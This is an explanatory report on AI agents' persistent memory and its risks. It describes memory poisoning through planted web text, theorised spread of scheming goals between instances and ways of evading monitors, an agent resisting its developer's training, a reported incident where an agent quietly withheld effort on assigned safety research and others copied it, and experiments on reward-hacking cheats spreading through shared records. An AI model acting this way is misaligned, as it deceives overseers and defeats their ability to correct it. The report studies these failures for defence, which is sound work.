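# Curating and reviewing what AI agents write to persistent memory

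## What AI agents write to memory and why their own conclusions are a concern

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts every session with no memory of earlier ones. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Whatever the model works out during a session exists only in its context window, the text it is currently processing, and is lost when the session ends. This hardly matters for one-off questions, but it matters a good deal for an AI agent, a language model with tools that let it edit files, run programs or send email on someone's behalf, often over days or weeks. Du's survey of the field, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), describes a debugging assistant with no memory that relearns the layout of the same codebase every Monday and retries the fix that broke it on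 Friday.

Developers' usual remedy is persistent memory, which is information that an agent stores outside the model's weights in one session and can read in later ones. The memory store that holds this information can be a folder of text files or a database that finds related entries using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Some of the stored material later returns to the context window, where the model reads it along with everything else. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a test built from tasks that depend on one another across sessions, agents with active memory completed over 80% of tasks, against roughly 45% for agents that had only a long context window.

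### The memory loop

Two equations in Du's survey describe how such an agent works:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The subscript t counts steps. At each step the agent receives an input x, such as a user's message or the output of a tool. M is the whole content of the memory store, R is the retrieval function that picks out entries that seem relevant to the input, and g is the agent's current goals. The policy π, in practice the language model and its instructions, uses the input, the retrieved entries and the goals to produce an action a. In the second equation, the update function U takes the old memory, the input, the action, the environment's response o and any signal of success or failure r, and produces the memory for the next step. U may append entries, summarize them, merge duplicates, settle contradictions or delete entries. Any such addition, change or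 deletion is a memory write.

So actions and memory shape each other, and Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. The notation separates goals from memories, but a language model receives both as text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that models process all their input as a single sequence, with no structural line between instructions and data. A stored sentence phrased as an instruction can therefore act as a goal, even though no user or developer set it as one.

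### Four write channels

To study how attackers corrupt agents' memories, Dash and colleagues first had to work out how content gets into memory. They found four channels, which differ in what triggers a write and what determines its content.

| Channel | What starts the write | What settles the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request such as "remember this" | The instruction itself |
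| Standing policy in the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions) | Any incoming material that might fit a rule such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgment of whether the material fits |
| Compaction of a long session | A full context window, or the end of the session | A summarizing prompt and the model's choice of what to keep |
| Turning experience into procedure | A new workflow, a recovered error, a user's correction or a success | The agent's judgment that its own work is worth repeating |

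The agent stores just what it was told only when it receives an explicit instruction. In the other three channels, it uses its own judgment to decide what to write, and this is how self-generated conclusions enter the store. A self-generated conclusion is something the agent inferred or decided, rather than something a user told it or a source stated. The rules guiding the agent's judgment are often loose. OpenClaw, one of the two agent systems in the study, had a prompt along the lines of "save relevant or important information", which leaves nearly everything to the model's interpretation. Typically, nothing checks the model's decision before the entry is stored.

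### How a guess becomes a rule

Suppose a programmer with a release due that afternoon asks a coding agent to fix a bug quickly. The agent fixes it and, under a standing policy to save anything useful, notes that "the user seems to prefer speed." That is a reasonable guess about that afternoon. A week later, in a second session, the agent reads the note and leaves out the half-hour run of slow tests. The programmer doesn't notice and accepts the change, and the agent writes a new note, "skip the slow tests." In a third session, the agent has that instruction in its context window, along with records of changes that went through without the tests. When it tidies its notes, it writes "tests are optional here." The record no longer includes the deadline, and the note looks like a fact about the project even though nobody decided that tests were optional.

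This is a small case of entrenchment, in which an agent reads back a stored goal, value or habit, acts on it and rewrites it until it is hard to change. The example is invented, but researchers have observed each of its steps separately.

Memory systems can remove the hedges from what they store, and agents may then act on a guess as if it were fact. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations for agents to use later. Both rewrote a hedged claim that a user named Alice had become an administrator as a flat assertion every time, while a control system that stored the conversation verbatim never did. An agent in charge of access rights, told falsely that "Alice's clearance is admin," wrongly granted 81% of requests on all five models tested. When told that Alice was "probably" an admin, it granted none on two of the models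 and between 24% and 40% on the other three.

When one user's hurry becomes a rule for the whole project, the memory's scope has widened, scope being the range of users, agents, projects and time to which a memory applies. *The Memory Trap* (2026) documents a similar case, in which an agent turned "go ahead, no need to check with me" into a standing note not to ask for confirmation before acting. The paper distinguishes widening that happens when the agent writes a note from widening that happens when it reads one. Careful wording cannot fully prevent this, because the agent may still infer a broader rule from a properly limited note. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had users mention in an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Five models recorded this in 78% to 100% of their notes, often as a general trait. Four of the five left out critical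 information more often in later answers on other subjects, by 5 to 14 percentage points, though part of that increase came simply from having had an earlier chat.

A faulty rule is hard to remove because the agent's conduct generates new evidence for it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. The rule shapes what the agent does, the agent infers new rules from the record of what it did, and the error reappears in a new entry. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove those records or the later entries. In their experiments, agents did better when they wrote rules for the current task and then discarded them. With Llama-4-Scout, the success rate on a set of simulated household tasks was 54.7% when the agent discarded its rules and 26.7% when it kept them. With a stronger model, the gap was much smaller, at 96.0% to 92.7%. These results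 show that keeping inferred rules can hurt performance. The evidence that the rules reproduce themselves is weaker, since it consists of associations between earlier and later entries.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, simulated the loop with agents that answered questions from a store they also wrote to and could not delete from. In 220 runs that began with 90% of the records false, all but 3.6% ended with a store that was either largely true or largely false. Stores ended up largely false in 85% of the runs with frontier models, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so using a stronger model did not prevent the failure. The setting is artificial, and the paper makes no claim about how often deployed stores go wrong. Changing how the agent looked up its records also shifted the failure rate by 50 percentage points, which suggests that retrieval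 design matters about as much as content.

### Error, attack and the agent's own goals

The note about tests began as an honest error, which can happen in ordinary circumstances. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models a scripted run in which an agent had chosen the more reliable of two tools and the tool had failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from the run, and then a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next job with access to the full record of both tools. It picked the less reliable tool in 11.6% of cases when the lesson was in memory, compared with 0.4% when memory held an irrelevant note. The effect was clear in six of the eleven models, while those from Anthropic and OpenAI showed little of it.

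A false conclusion in memory tends to keep an agent from the experience that would correct it. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that meets a few timeouts, records that the service has failed, then avoids it and so never learns that it works again. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) found 16 simulated household tasks on which agents kept acting on a wrong diagnosis of their own failures. None of the 121 reflections the agents wrote named the object they were supposed to find. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent in a building game had recorded the false belief that towers must be thrown rather than placed. When the researchers erased that belief from its file, its towers got significantly taller.

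Outsiders can also plant text in an agent's memory. In one example from Dash and colleagues, a web page contains an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor login, and the agent saves this as a preference. In their tests, such text entered memory 34% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% of the time in Hermes, which ran on the same model but writes to memory more freely. The best of the tested filters for malicious instructions, used as supplied, detected 84% of the attacks that contained telltale commands but only 43% of those worded as ordinary facts. Cahyono found that two of five models, after summarizing an article with one planted line, always recorded the line as the user's own wish for short answers without warnings. Their notes did not show that the preference came from the article.

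An agent can also store a goal that neither its developer nor its user chose, even without scheming to do so. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Seth Herd argues that new beliefs change how an agent applies the values it already has. He imagines an agent that concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs and stores that conclusion. Its commitment to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people would then apply very differently, even though nobody had changed the commitment itself. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has argued that agents with long-term goals also have a reason to deliberately record those goals where later sessions will pick them up. These concerns rest mainly on argument, and Herd describes the signs in existing models as early and noisy.

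The same note can come from an honest mistake, planted text, or an agent's own goals. An agent might write "Tests are optional here" because it generalized from one rushed afternoon of work, because an attacker put the line in a project file, or because it aims to reduce the checks on its work. Tracing a note to its source helps most against planted text, because there is an outside document to find. Comparing a note with the evidence usually exposes an honest mistake. But an agent pursuing its own goal also chooses the evidence that accompanies the note, and a second copy of the same model reviewing the note may share that goal.

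### Where a scheme can act

The earliest chance to review a memory is at a write gate, a check by a person or a program that the memory must pass before it enters the store. The memory has not yet influenced anything, so nothing derived from it has to be found and corrected. The drawback is the review burden, which is the time and attention that checking takes and the loss of care when there is too much to check. Automatic gates save that time but need a sound test. Chen and colleagues tried a gate that admitted only entries consistent with the rest of the store, and it protected false entries in stores that were already mostly false.

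A related approach lets the agent write to memory and inspects the changes right after. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents hold ordinary 24-turn conversations with no attacker involved. The agents' notes shifted toward acting without permission about as much as they did when the conversation contained a planted instruction. To fix this, the researchers had a separate model read the changes and undo the dangerous ones, which cut their measure of harm to near zero but raised many false alarms.

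Consolidation, the rewriting of many memories or transcripts into fewer and shorter ones, can also introduce errors because hedges and rare details get lost. In an illustration by Du, an instruction never to call the production database directly survives one round of summarizing but is gone by the third. The rules for consolidation can require a rewritten entry to keep its original tentative phrasing and its provenance, the record of where a memory came from, who wrote it, when, and what has changed it since.

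When retrieving memories, a system can withhold entries whose scope doesn't cover the current task, or attach a warning to doubtful ones. Warnings seem less effective than withholding. When Kwon labeled a false memory "unverified," some models ignored the label. Explicitly telling the agents to distrust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but they then referred every request to a human, even when the memory was correct.

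The last chance to catch a false memory is when the agent acts, because it can then check the memory against another source. In Kwon's access test, adding an authoritative staff directory brought wrong grants to zero on all three models tried, with no needless referrals. This check works where an independent record exists and is correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false memory can cause an action without providing any support for it, so the check also requires more than a log of which memories the agent consulted.

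Research covers these points unevenly. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sorts 435 works on agents with lasting state by the stages of memory they address. Retrieval appears in 269 and writing in 200, but the survey found that most systems treat the decision to write as "a fixed extraction policy rather than a governed choice," keeping what is salient or easy to compress. Only 68 works address the prior question of which observations to keep, and 87 address validating an entry before it takes effect, a stage the survey calls "the missing gate." These counts are estimates of scope, not a census, but most of the searches targeted work on governance, so the shortfall is less likely to be an artifact of the search. The share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or undoing memories rose from 12% to 46% between 2023 and 2026. Just 27 of the 435 offered any way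 to roll back decisions that a bad memory had affected, and none reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required.

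## Redwood Research's case for countermeasures, and Anthropic's answer

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, which Alex Mallen of Redwood Research wrote in May 2025, is about scheming, in which an AI deliberately pursues goals that its developers would reject and hides this from them. Most research on scheming is about whether training could produce a model that schemes. Mallen argues that a model could finish training well behaved, or nearly so, and later become a consistent schemer because of what it writes to memory. He calls this memetic spread because the goal would pass through memory from one instance (a running copy of the model) to another, much as an idea passes between people.

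### From one instance's note to a shared goal

The process starts with a rare disposition. Mallen imagines a model that, in some contexts, comes to dislike how its developer handles AI welfare, the well-being that AI systems may have. Usually little follows. The model might replace some of the filler text it has to process with something more pleasant. Occasionally, an instance secretly writes a prominent note to make later instances care more about AI welfare. It uses a memory store that people can't read because it expects the company to object to the cost. Over time the concern could grow strong enough to motivate instances to seek power over the company, for example by covertly corrupting the data that will train future models. Mallen adds that the motive might be justifiable. Even so, nobody at the company would have chosen the goal or known about it.

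This note differs from the one about skipping tests, which lasted only because later sessions happened to read it and act on it. An instance with a long-term goal has a reason to pass it on to later instances, since they can then work toward it too, while an instance that only wants to finish today's task does not. If both kinds of goals turn up now and then, Mallen expects instances to pass on the long-term ones more often, and he thinks many long-term goals that involve gaining influence are dangerous.

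Memory makes this possible, and it could be a store of text or embeddings, a shared codebase, a company's chat channels, or regular retraining on recent work. Mallen expects developers to provide some memory of this kind because instances working on the same large project need to share what they know.

Testing before release would probably miss the problem, because the goal is rare or absent at that point. Testers could build an artificial memory store as large as a real one, but it would lack the selection pressures of a store in which instances have spent months writing notes, acting on them, and keeping some while dropping others. Testers can't replay that process because their budget is far smaller than the deployment's.

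In 2025, Mallen called the risk "currently speculative." He knew of no clear example of it, and he couldn't say which kind of memory the goals would spread through.

### Where such a goal might come from

Mallen's example takes the model's discontent as given. One explanation is that new beliefs change how an agent applies its values, an effect Seth Herd described a little earlier in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. Herd also points out that a conclusion is worth remembering only if it would change what one does. This makes a write gate hard to design, because the notes most worth keeping are also the ones that can shift an agent's conduct, and Herd sees no neat way to separate useful lessons from those that alter its values. He then describes "value crystallization," in which an agent that keeps reflecting on its beliefs and values settles into a coherent set. The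 result could be better or worse than the starting point, and might depend on the order in which the agent learned things.

A 2026 essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes when an agent might revise its goals, which it calls reflective goal-formation. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest may find that these aims conflict in a particular task and rank one above the others. It may face a situation where human preferences give no clear answer. It may also change its mind on a philosophical question. For example, an agent that values the welfare of conscious beings could come to believe that consciousness doesn't exist, and then have to decide what to value instead. Developers sometimes encourage this kind of reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will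 examine those values and come to endorse them as its own.

An agent with persistent memory can save a revised value and start from it in the next session. The essay calls this reflection "infectious" when several instances share a memory store. It also describes how different kinds of change could build on each other. An agent might acquire a bad goal that surfaces only in certain situations, turn it into a coherent long-term goal by reflecting on it, and then pass it on through shared memory.

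The full sequence is still hypothetical, and some of its steps could be welcome. The essay gives the example of an agent that extends its moral concern to animals, which many people would approve of. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether a change in values is good rather than reject every note about values, and that judgment is much harder than checking whether a fact is true.

### Would patient goals spread?

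A commenter on Mallen's post objected that long-term goals may spread poorly through memory. A note whose benefits appear quickly goes through many rounds of copying and selection, while one whose benefits appear slowly goes through few. If an agent's memories were judged over six months, for instance, there would be only a couple of rounds a year. On this view, notes that encourage sloppy work or cheating on tasks should outcompete notes that encourage gaining power slowly. The commenter also thought that training shapes a model more strongly than memory does, so a model that finished training without power-seeking goals would be unlikely to get them from its notes. Notes leave the model's weights unchanged, and the commenter doubted that even a deliberate search would find one that could turn a current model into a schemer.

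Mallen replied that he expects dangerous goals to arise when an instance reasons its way to one, perhaps because it has a very ambitious task, rather than because such goals are easy to stumble on. He expects the goal to persist because the instance then works to keep it. Such reasoning is more natural in deployment, where an agent may stay on a project for months and later instances can continue or undo what it began, than in training, where the work a model does in an episode has almost no effect on the world afterwards.

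He gave the example of an agent whose job is to improve how people supervise AI, and whose developer keeps training it as it works. The agent notices that it could cheat. If it works honestly, training might replace it with a version that cheats more, so it has a reason to protect its present goal from training. That goal is a good one, but the agent would still be resisting its developer's control.

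The exchange narrowed the disagreement. The reader accepted that deployed agents would think about long-term consequences more naturally, but still thought scheming was unlikely to spread while memories are text. The reader was less sure about other kinds of memory. Mallen agreed that good behavior in training is reassuring, but did not think it was enough to make this risk smaller than the risk of scheming that begins in training.

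The behavior observed so far looks more like what the reader predicted. The drift toward unauthorized action that Xu and colleagues found and the dropped confirmation step in *The Memory Trap* both make the immediate task quicker, and neither requires planning. But this is weak evidence against Mallen, because a long-term goal would be rarer and an agent pursuing one would try to hide it.

### Countermeasures for the memory store

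Mallen points out that a developer facing memetic spread would have one advantage because the model was not a consistent schemer at the start. The developer can return the model to its initial state at almost any time and use it to look for the problem.

One of his proposals is to keep memory legible, for instance by storing it as text, so that people and programs can audit it. He concedes that text may be less competitive than other forms of memory and that a model might easily hide a message in it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that text files are easy to copy, so an agent could take everything it had learned to new instances without stealing the model's weights. The essay still favors text, because a developer can read a changed goal in a file and delete it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already keeps memory files in plain text, and experience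 with them provides some evidence of how useful legibility is.

To check the store, Mallen suggests periodically asking the model whether its memory shows signs of a spreading goal. But the model has to read the notes to judge them, and if it agrees with what it reads, it may choose not to report it. Training the model to be honest could help. The developer could also repeat its safety tests throughout the deployment, but Mallen concedes that this takes substantial resources and that the testing team may already be busy with the next model. He doesn't estimate how many hours either check would need.

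Statistics offer a way around the problem of reviewers being persuaded by the memories they read. A program could count how often agents refer to each memory, and the developer could look for memories that change the behavior of agents that read them. Mallen names no drawback, but a good note on how to run a project's tests will also have many readers and change what they do. The statistics can help a reviewer decide where to look first, but the reviewer still has to judge the note.

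Using several separate stores, or giving some instances no memory, would limit how far a note could travel. The developer could also delete the stores from time to time. Mallen doesn't explain the drawbacks, but he leaves separate stores and legible memory off his list of measures that might remove much of the risk with little loss of the model's abilities. He argues that agents do better work by sharing what they know. If so, dividing the store means that one group has to rediscover what another has learned.

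Mallen's list does include a reviewer that doesn't share the memories. It is a fresh copy of the model that checks the agent's actions without reading its notes, so the notes can't influence it. Mallen concedes that it may overlook bad actions for lack of context, and that it may need more computation because it can't reuse what the agent has already done. The missing context can also cause false alarms. A reviewer that had never seen the note "tests are optional here" would probably object when an agent skipped the tests, whether or not the team had really agreed to skip them. The 2026 essay warns that the gap between reviewer and agent will widen as the agent accumulates months of experience. It also advises hiding a trusted reviewer's verdicts from the agent, which could otherwise learn how to evade the reviewer.

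### Anthropic's argument from monitored text

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic's own staff used widely but that it had released to only a few customers. The report rated the overall risk from misaligned behavior, meaning behavior at odds with what the developer intends, as very low but higher than for earlier models. Section 5.5.3 addresses the kind of spread that worries Mallen. Anthropic accepts that testing can't rule out context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular situations, but argues that it would have trouble spreading from one instance to many without anyone noticing.

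If a Claude Code instance came across information that triggered a bad goal and tried to pass that goal to other sessions, it would have to use code, internal messages or posts that it asked users to make. These are all text that automated monitors check or employees see in the course of their work. Anthropic expects similar limits on what can pass through compaction within a single long session. It acknowledges that a model might write in a form that nobody could interpret, or find a channel that nobody watched, but it considers this risk low. Mythos Preview didn't seem to produce encoded reasoning in training, and recent models often struggle to write complex ciphers that a monitor can't decode.

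Anthropic also thinks that if a large piece of such information reached hundreds of instances within a few days, somebody operating an agent or studying its safety would probably come across it. This helps against attacks that take days and damage that people can repair, but much less when a single quick action does permanent harm. Anthropic expects that an early attempt would probably be noticed, either because the goal failed to spread far and left evidence behind, or because the resulting misbehavior was easy to detect. Spread over the open internet would be monitored less, but few outsiders had access to the model, and any agent that carried the goal back into the company would be under the same oversight as the others.

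In effect, Anthropic is relying on people and programs to notice a bad note after an agent has written it, with no write gate to stop it beforehand. This works best for long or strange messages, such as a plan that assigns steps to different instances. A short note that reads like ordinary advice is harder to notice. An employee could see "tests are optional here" several times and not find it odd. Section 5.5.3 also doesn't include memory stores in its examples of channels. An incident at Anthropic, in which one agent's note in a shared notebook changed what other agents did, is a practical test of the claim.

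### How long the argument will hold

Mallen responded in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026). He largely agreed with Anthropic about Mythos Preview, and he found that Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta had not discussed this kind of spread in their reports on recent models. His main concern was how much of Anthropic's case depends on the model's limitations. Anthropic acknowledges that agents planning out of sight might find ways around its safeguards, but says this would take more care and strategic skill than Mythos Preview usually shows. Mallen expects models to have that skill soon. They might then be able to bypass the monitored channels by breaking into the company's systems and altering other instances' memory files or instructions.

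Mallen also thinks this route to scheming demands less of a model than the one through training, because a model that acquires its goal after its safety tests doesn't have to hide it during them. He cites Grok, xAI's chatbot, as an example of a trait spreading in deployment, referring to the period when it often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The episode supports the idea that odd traits can spread, but because it happened in public posts, it provides little evidence about whether a hidden goal could spread through a memory store.

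Mallen considers two arguments that Anthropic might use once its models are more capable. The first is that if earlier deployments showed no such spread, the next one probably won't either. He finds this somewhat reasonable when successive deployments are alike, but he expects growing ability to make the spread possible, so a clean record with weaker models provides less evidence each time. Anthropic could also argue that a model wouldn't wait for a good opportunity, so its first attempts would mostly come at times when monitors could catch them. Mallen replies that a model with no good opportunity might not try at all, in which case most attempts would come when they were likely to succeed. He allows that a model whose goal ends with the current task can't wait and might take more risks.

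He asks Anthropic to treat the spread of misalignment between instances as a separate risk pathway in its risk reports. He also asks it to assess whether a model's motives stay stable over a deployment, because the reports' overall assessment assumes that they do. For an agent with persistent memory, this assessment would mean testing it again with the notes it has accumulated.

Anthropic's later assessment still relies on the limits of its models. The first of the eight claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

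METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers assessed misalignment in general, without focusing on memory, but their doubts bear directly on section 5.5.3, which depends on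 somebody noticing what agents write to one another.

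## The shared notebook at Anthropic: one agent's note changes what others do

In section 5.2.2 of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had changed what several others did by writing in a notebook they shared. The entry was readable and researchers could have opened the notebook at any time, but it took about three days for anyone to find it.

### The entry and its discovery

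The essay *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), on the website yage.ai, describes several Claude agents doing safety research on how training data might make a model misbehave without monitors noticing. The agents shared one notebook and sent their results to a scoring program. Researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly. They followed progress through the scores, the datasets the agents produced and written summaries.

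One agent became uneasy about the work. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, it noted that it was in effect helping data get past safety monitoring. It recognized that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but still decided to stop looking for new methods and only improve the existing ones. It recorded that decision in the notebook. Other agents then did the same.

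The scores stayed normal, presumably because improved versions of old methods scored well enough. After three days, somebody thought progress was too slow, opened the notebook and found that the refusal had spread. Other failures in the same report took longer to find. In one, a filter for biological risks did not run on a stream of about 133 million contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, and no alarm revealed the gap.

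It is unclear how much the entry influenced the other agents' decisions. The agents had the same task and presumably much the same training, so some might have reached the same decision unprompted. To find out, researchers would have to hide the entry from some agents and compare their decisions with the others'. The answer matters for governing memory, because blocking a note does little good if its readers would have reached the same conclusion anyway.

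### Withheld effort or a defensible refusal

The incident breached none of Anthropic's safeguards. According to the yage.ai essay, the company was troubled that a model had held back effort on safety work without anyone noticing promptly, and that the behavior had spread between agents through the notebook. Anthropic expects such cases to become harder to catch if it automates more of its safety research or if agents stop writing their reasons in shared text.

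Anthropic's report considers eight routes to catastrophe, one of which is small amounts of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) spread across safety research. Claim 5.2 of the report is that catastrophic harm from this route is "likely to be mitigated." In the essay's summary of the argument, moderate slowdowns do no critical harm, severe ones are noticeable in the progress of the whole project, and researchers remain skeptical of what models produce. The notebook incident partly supports this, since a person did notice that the project was slow. The essay objects that researchers have to see something odd before their skepticism can help, and the normal scores gave them no reason to look.

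Zvi Mowshowitz is more sympathetic to the agent in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an entry in his AI newsletter. Anthropic had asked it to invent ways of making models misaligned, which could do harm as easily as prevent it. He asks whether the company wants Claude to go along with such a request, and how confident an agent can be about the setting it is in. He agrees that quietly doing less is bad and could become dangerous, but he thinks a model that is going to refuse must be free to refuse openly. He guesses that the failure was one of process, perhaps combined with a lack of trust, rather than alignment.

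"Quietly" is only partly accurate, because the agent recorded its decision where its supervisors could have read it, but they weren't reading it. That supports Mowshowitz's view of the first agent. It does less to justify what the later agents did, because by then the group had adopted a research policy that nobody at Anthropic had chosen, however good the reason for it. A researcher needed to know about the refusal on the first day, whether or not it was right.

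The incident only partly supports Anthropic's argument from April that people or monitors would notice misalignment spreading through text. Somebody did notice within days, while the harm was still easy to repair, but they noticed slow progress rather than anything in the text itself. Mowshowitz doubts the argument more generally, citing one of Anthropic's evaluations in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

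### What a write gate would have done with the entry

No check on Anthropic's shared notebook stopped the entry. Most of the usual designs for such checks would have let it through, because it was an honest, correctly attributed account of what an agent had decided and why.

A filter for planted instructions checks for commands and text from untrusted sources, and the entry contained neither. A filter for harmful content could have made matters worse, because it would have been more likely to block notes on how to make a model misbehave, which were the assigned work, than an agent's note declining to do more of that work.

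The entry would also have passed a check for truth, since the agent had in fact stopped looking for new methods. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team used a similar check when it set 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents coordinated on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. This suits claims about software, but a decision to narrow the search isn't a finding, so such an arbiter would have had no reason to examine it.

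Chen and colleagues tried a gate that compares each entry with the rest of the store. Such a gate might have caught the first refusal, because it conflicted with earlier notes about finding new methods. But once several agents had recorded the refusal, the same gate would have been an obstacle to a note proposing a new method, because that note would have conflicted with theirs.

Provenance rules would have added little. They would have required the entry to show that an agent had made the decision without a researcher's approval, but nothing suggests that the other agents were mistaken about this, and they followed the entry anyway. Consolidation could have hidden the problem by reducing the entry to a summary such as "concentrate on refining existing methods". Later agents would have received the same direction without the objection behind it, and a researcher would have taken it for an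 ordinary plan.

A person approving every entry would very probably have caught this one, since it stated both the decision and the reason. That person would have to read everything several agents write, though, and the researchers were relying on scores and summaries instead. Rejecting the entry would have kept the decision from the other agents, but the first agent would still have stopped searching, and a system that discards rejected entries would also have discarded the clearest explanation of why it stopped.

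The best gate for this entry is a rule that flags any note that drops, narrows or replaces part of the assigned task. A second model could compare every entry with the assignment and send only the mismatches to a person. This mismatch would be easy to spot, because the researchers had asked for new methods and the agent wrote that it had stopped looking for them. But research agents routinely abandon lines of work for ordinary reasons, and a note such as "I stopped looking for new methods because the last ten failed" changes the task just as much. Flagging those notes too would add to the reviewers' work with every dead end, while flagging only moral objections would miss an agent that gives a technical reason for a refusal.

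The rule also works only if agents record what they decide. If an agent kept refining old methods without recording that decision, there would be nothing to flag. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, because it found that its training had accidentally exposed models' reasoning to grading in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. Such grading can teach a model to write what the grader wants to see. Counting the new methods in the agents' submissions would be a useful backup, since the count would have fallen whatever the notebook contained.

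How reviewers handle flagged entries will probably affect what agents write next. If reviewers simply delete objections, an agent that notices has a reason to withhold the next one. If a researcher responds to the flag by answering the objection or changing the task, the review gate also gives agents the open way to refuse that Mowshowitz wants.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

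We can't tell from an incident what the agents would have done without the note, but we can test this with experiments. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments on the related question of whether agents copy a teammate's cheating. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 80% of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

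Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote such code anyway. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared file of their teammates' submissions, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected."

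When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even with an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when the instructions omitted that sentence. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The same change raised it from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra.

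Marking the cheat as bad but leaving it in view did not stop other agents from copying it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The 59 cases are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because many agents elsewhere cheated with an empty record. The audit result is clearer, and it suggests that a write gate should keep a rejected entry away from other agents instead of storing it with a label. Vaid proposes testing whether removal stops the spread.

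Comments beside the cheat varied in their effect. With gpt-4.1, a header saying that the record was for information only reduced cheating from 86% to 80%, which fits Kwon's finding that some models ignored an "unverified" label on a false memory. A note above the code saying that the test was known to be faulty reduced cheating from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna. With gpt-5.6-luna, 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat when an honest agent had left a note in the record explaining why it gave up on the task, compared with 81 without the note. When the cheat carried no label, a warning in the team's chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was still unlabeled, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. This is evidence for checking an entry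 before other agents can treat it as settled.

These agents were mostly reading teammates' current work on the same problem rather than stored notes, but one experiment came closer to testing notes. An agent that could see either an accepted cheat or an empty record solved a problem and wrote notes. A fresh agent then tackled a new problem with only those notes. The fresh agents cheated in 39% of cases when the notes came from an agent that had seen the cheat and 32% when they came from one that hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance with 168 agents in each group. When the same agent continued to the new problem within one conversation, the rates were 70% and 32%. Cheating therefore carried over strongly within a conversation and weakly, if at all, through notes. However, the result depends on what the first agents happened to write, and the agents sharing the notebook at Anthropic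 were all still working on one task.

In these experiments, all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the identical code when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. An agent's past work can therefore strongly influence it even without a team.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, and it also gives a stuck agent a method that works. The notebook entry offered no way around an obstacle, so if it changed the other agents' conduct, it must have acted more like permission or persuasion. No researcher had approved the refusal, but nobody had objected to it for three days, and the scores had stayed normal.

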